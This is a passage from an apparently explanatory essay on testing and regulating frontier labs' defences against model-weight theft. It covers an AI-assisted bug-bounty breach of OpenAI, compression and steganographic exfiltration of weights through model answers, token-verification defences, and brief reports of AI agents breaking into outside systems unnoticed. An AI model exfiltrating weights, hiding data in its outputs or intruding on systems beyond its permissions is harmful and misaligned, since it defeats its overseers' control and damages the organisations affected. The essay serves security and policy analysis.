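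The testers would also need something safe to steal. A lab could create a decoy file of random numbers, as large as the real weights, and protect it the same way. Testers could then try to copy the whole file out of the building, which bug bounty hunters can't do with real weights. They could also pose as recruiters to see whether employees report the approach.

OpenAI already uses some outside testers. SecurityWeek reported in March 2025 that the security company SpecterOps would run continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI also worked with CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, to look for security flaws in products such as ChatGPT Agent. The work with CAISI can show whether an attacker could hijack a customer's agent, but finding that an agent is safe to use doesn't show that the underlying model's weights are hard to steal.

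### The break-in at OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, used Claude to hunt for bugs at OpenAI. They began on July 23, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Their own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, describes how by July 25 they had taken over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and could use them to reach OpenAI's private code.

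To prove this without learning anything sensitive, they used an employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to propose a harmless change to the company's main code repository. They then stopped testing and told OpenAI. The Express Tribune reports that they didn't examine the code, and that they said the same access might have extended to employees' email and workplace chat.

The researchers told CBS News that the break-in took "less than 72 hours". They spent under $3,000 on the AI, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026), and OpenAI paid them $6,500. One of the flaws was in another company's software, which OpenAI's bounty did not cover. A bounty hunter who tested only the systems it covered might have missed the way in.

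OpenAI later expanded its use of outside testers. On November 2, it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to attack its defences, and that it was raising its bug bounties. On November 6, it announced that Hacktron would test its systems' connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hiring Hacktron to look for more weaknesses of this kind fits the idea that attention follows demonstrations, although OpenAI had arranged simulated attacks long before the break-in.

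The researchers did not try to reach any model weights, so the case did not test any further defences between the source code and the weights. But source code can reveal how a lab trains its models, which may be worth as much to a rival as the weights. A spy could also use an employee's account to learn who has access to the weights and where the lab keeps them.

OpenAI can fix these particular flaws. It is more worrying that three people got this far in three days, because a state with hundreds of hackers could presumably do so too. The case is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would catch such an attacker, because the researchers stopped early and reported themselves.

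### Testing one step at a time

A lab can't measure the yearly chance of weight theft directly, but it can test some of the steps a thief would have to take. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance each year that a state tries to steal a lab's weights. If it tries, it has a 40% chance of getting into the network. Once inside, it has a 40% chance of reaching the weights, and then a 25% chance of getting a full copy out before the lab stops it. The yearly chance of theft is

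0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 2%.

No test can reveal how likely a state is to try to steal the weights. The other three figures are easier to estimate, because testers can attempt those steps many times. If tests showed that a thief who reached the weights had only a 5% chance of getting them out, the yearly chance of theft would fall to 0.4%.

One useful measure is how long defenders take to notice a planted intruder. A tester with the lab's permission could start behaving like a thief on an unannounced day, then record when somebody responds. Ten such tests in a year would provide far more evidence about the defences than another year without a known theft.

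Even a perfect score would leave a lot of doubt. If the defenders caught all ten intruders, the highest rate of missed intruders consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, would be

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

They would have to catch 59 in a row to bring this figure below 5%. The figure would also apply only to intruders like the testers, and a state's best hackers may be harder to catch.

Some accidents in summer 2026 suggest that detection can be slow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't know until a week later. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests, and two of the organisations did not notice (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). None of these cases involved a thief near a lab's weights, where monitoring should be much stricter.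 But a week is long enough to copy two terabytes at 26 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections.

Counting the people who could copy the weights doesn't require a simulated attack at all. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance a year of helping a spy, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one helps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

With 50 people, it is about 5%. The count should include administrators who can give themselves access and any staff at cloud companies who can reach the weights. Otherwise, a lab could improve its figure just by moving work to a contractor.

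### How fast could the weights leave?

A lab can also measure how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 16 million seconds,

or about 185 days. To check that the limit works, staff could try to send a dummy file past it by every route they can think of.

A thief could shorten the wait by compressing the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that most compression research aims to make models cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can use much stronger compression that damages the model, then repair it with further training after the theft.

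To see how much this matters, Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who already controls a server that answers customers' questions. The lab inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers to accounts that the thief controls. The number of days needed is

*T* = *M* ÷ (*c* × *E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the size of the weights in bits and *c* is how many times smaller compression makes them. The lab sends *E* bits a day to each user, the thief controls *N* accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the lab has a probability *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*.

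The next table applies this to the two-terabyte file, assuming the thief can use the full megabit per second and the lab has a 1% chance of noticing each day.

| Compression | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 16% |
| 16 times smaller | 11.6 | 89% |
| 100 times smaller | 1.9 | 98% |

The evidence for 16-fold compression comes mainly from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Brown and colleagues compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it further to recover lost accuracy, using about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used for training. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6%. When they gave a model with random weights the same extra training, it did no better than guessing, so the compressed weights must have kept most of the original model's knowledge.

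Results for larger models are less clear. A model with seven billion parameters scored 48.5% on the same test after compression to 1.52 bits per parameter, compared with about 70% reported for the original by its developer, Alibaba. It received much less repair training, which may explain some of the loss. The suggestion that thieves could shrink a model 100 times or more relies partly on how closely the compressed numbers in a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. Brown and colleagues did not repair and test that model when compressed that much. A lab therefore shouldn't count on having 185 days, but two days may be too pessimistic.

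To make a thief with 16-fold compression wait 185 days, the lab would have to lower its limit to 62,500 bits per second, which is enough for only about 39 conversations at once.

A lab with many customers can try to reduce the other quantities in the formula. Finding fake accounts lowers *N*. Sending customers less data lowers *E*, though labs are likely to send more as people use AI for voice and video. To lower *s*, a lab can check whether its answers contain hidden data.

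In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to do this. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so a thief who controls the server can hide a message in the choices. If the lab fixes the random numbers in advance, a second, trusted computer can repeat some of the requests and check that it gets the same tokens. Chips round their calculations slightly differently, so even an honest server's tokens sometimes differ, and a thief can still hide a little data among these differences. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that, on a model with 30 billion parameters, their check would make the theft take more than 200 times as long, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. In the example with 16-fold compression, the theft would then take over six years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

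The check fails if the thief has taken over the second computer as well. It also does nothing about an employee who carries the weights out on a drive, a method Brown and colleagues exclude from their model.

Brown and colleagues recommend forensic watermarks as a cheap defence. These are hidden patterns in the weights that would let a lab prove a stolen copy was its own. They could help expose a company that sold a stolen model, but probably not a state that used one in secret, because investigators would first have to get hold of the suspected copy.

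### Who can require a test?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can show they comply. Developers who sign it must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also consider other attackers they expect, but the code does not explicitly require protection against states. It recommends independent security reviews and simulated attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The act lets the European Commission fine developers that break its rules up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

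California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The law doesn't require outsiders to test the protections. Developers must report certain serious incidents, but weight theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. A lab that discovered a theft before it hurt anyone might have no duty under that law to report it.

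American federal proposals have relied more on cooperation. The Cipher Brief article calls for voluntary security guidelines, a lead federal agency for AI security and a centre where labs can share information about threats. The White House included such a centre in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would go further by making security a legal duty for all large developers.

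DORA is a stronger model than either the EU code or SB 53, because financial regulators can order a test, approve what it covers and see the results. A similar law for frontier labs could guarantee testers the access to internal systems that Anthropic says RAND lacked. It could also stop a lab from leaving its weakest systems out of the test or hiring the most lenient testers.

Passing such a test would still not prove that a lab was safe because, as Herley argues, nobody can observe that a system is secure. The testers might have overlooked a weakness that a state would find, and the lab might change its systems the following week. A regulator could reduce the risk from later changes by running frequent small tests between the large ones.

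Publishing the results would let outsiders judge the labs, but it could also help thieves. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security accidentally released more than 800 pages about the Aurora test in response to a request about an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name. A regulator could keep the technical details secret and publish only a few figures, such as how much help the testers needed and how many days they went unnoticed.

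Even those figures would be useful to a spy choosing between labs. The Bank of England can hide each bank's results among those of many others, but there are so few frontier labs that readers might guess which one had failed. A regulator might have to give each lab's results only to the lab and the government, and publish nothing until the lab had fixed its weaknesses.
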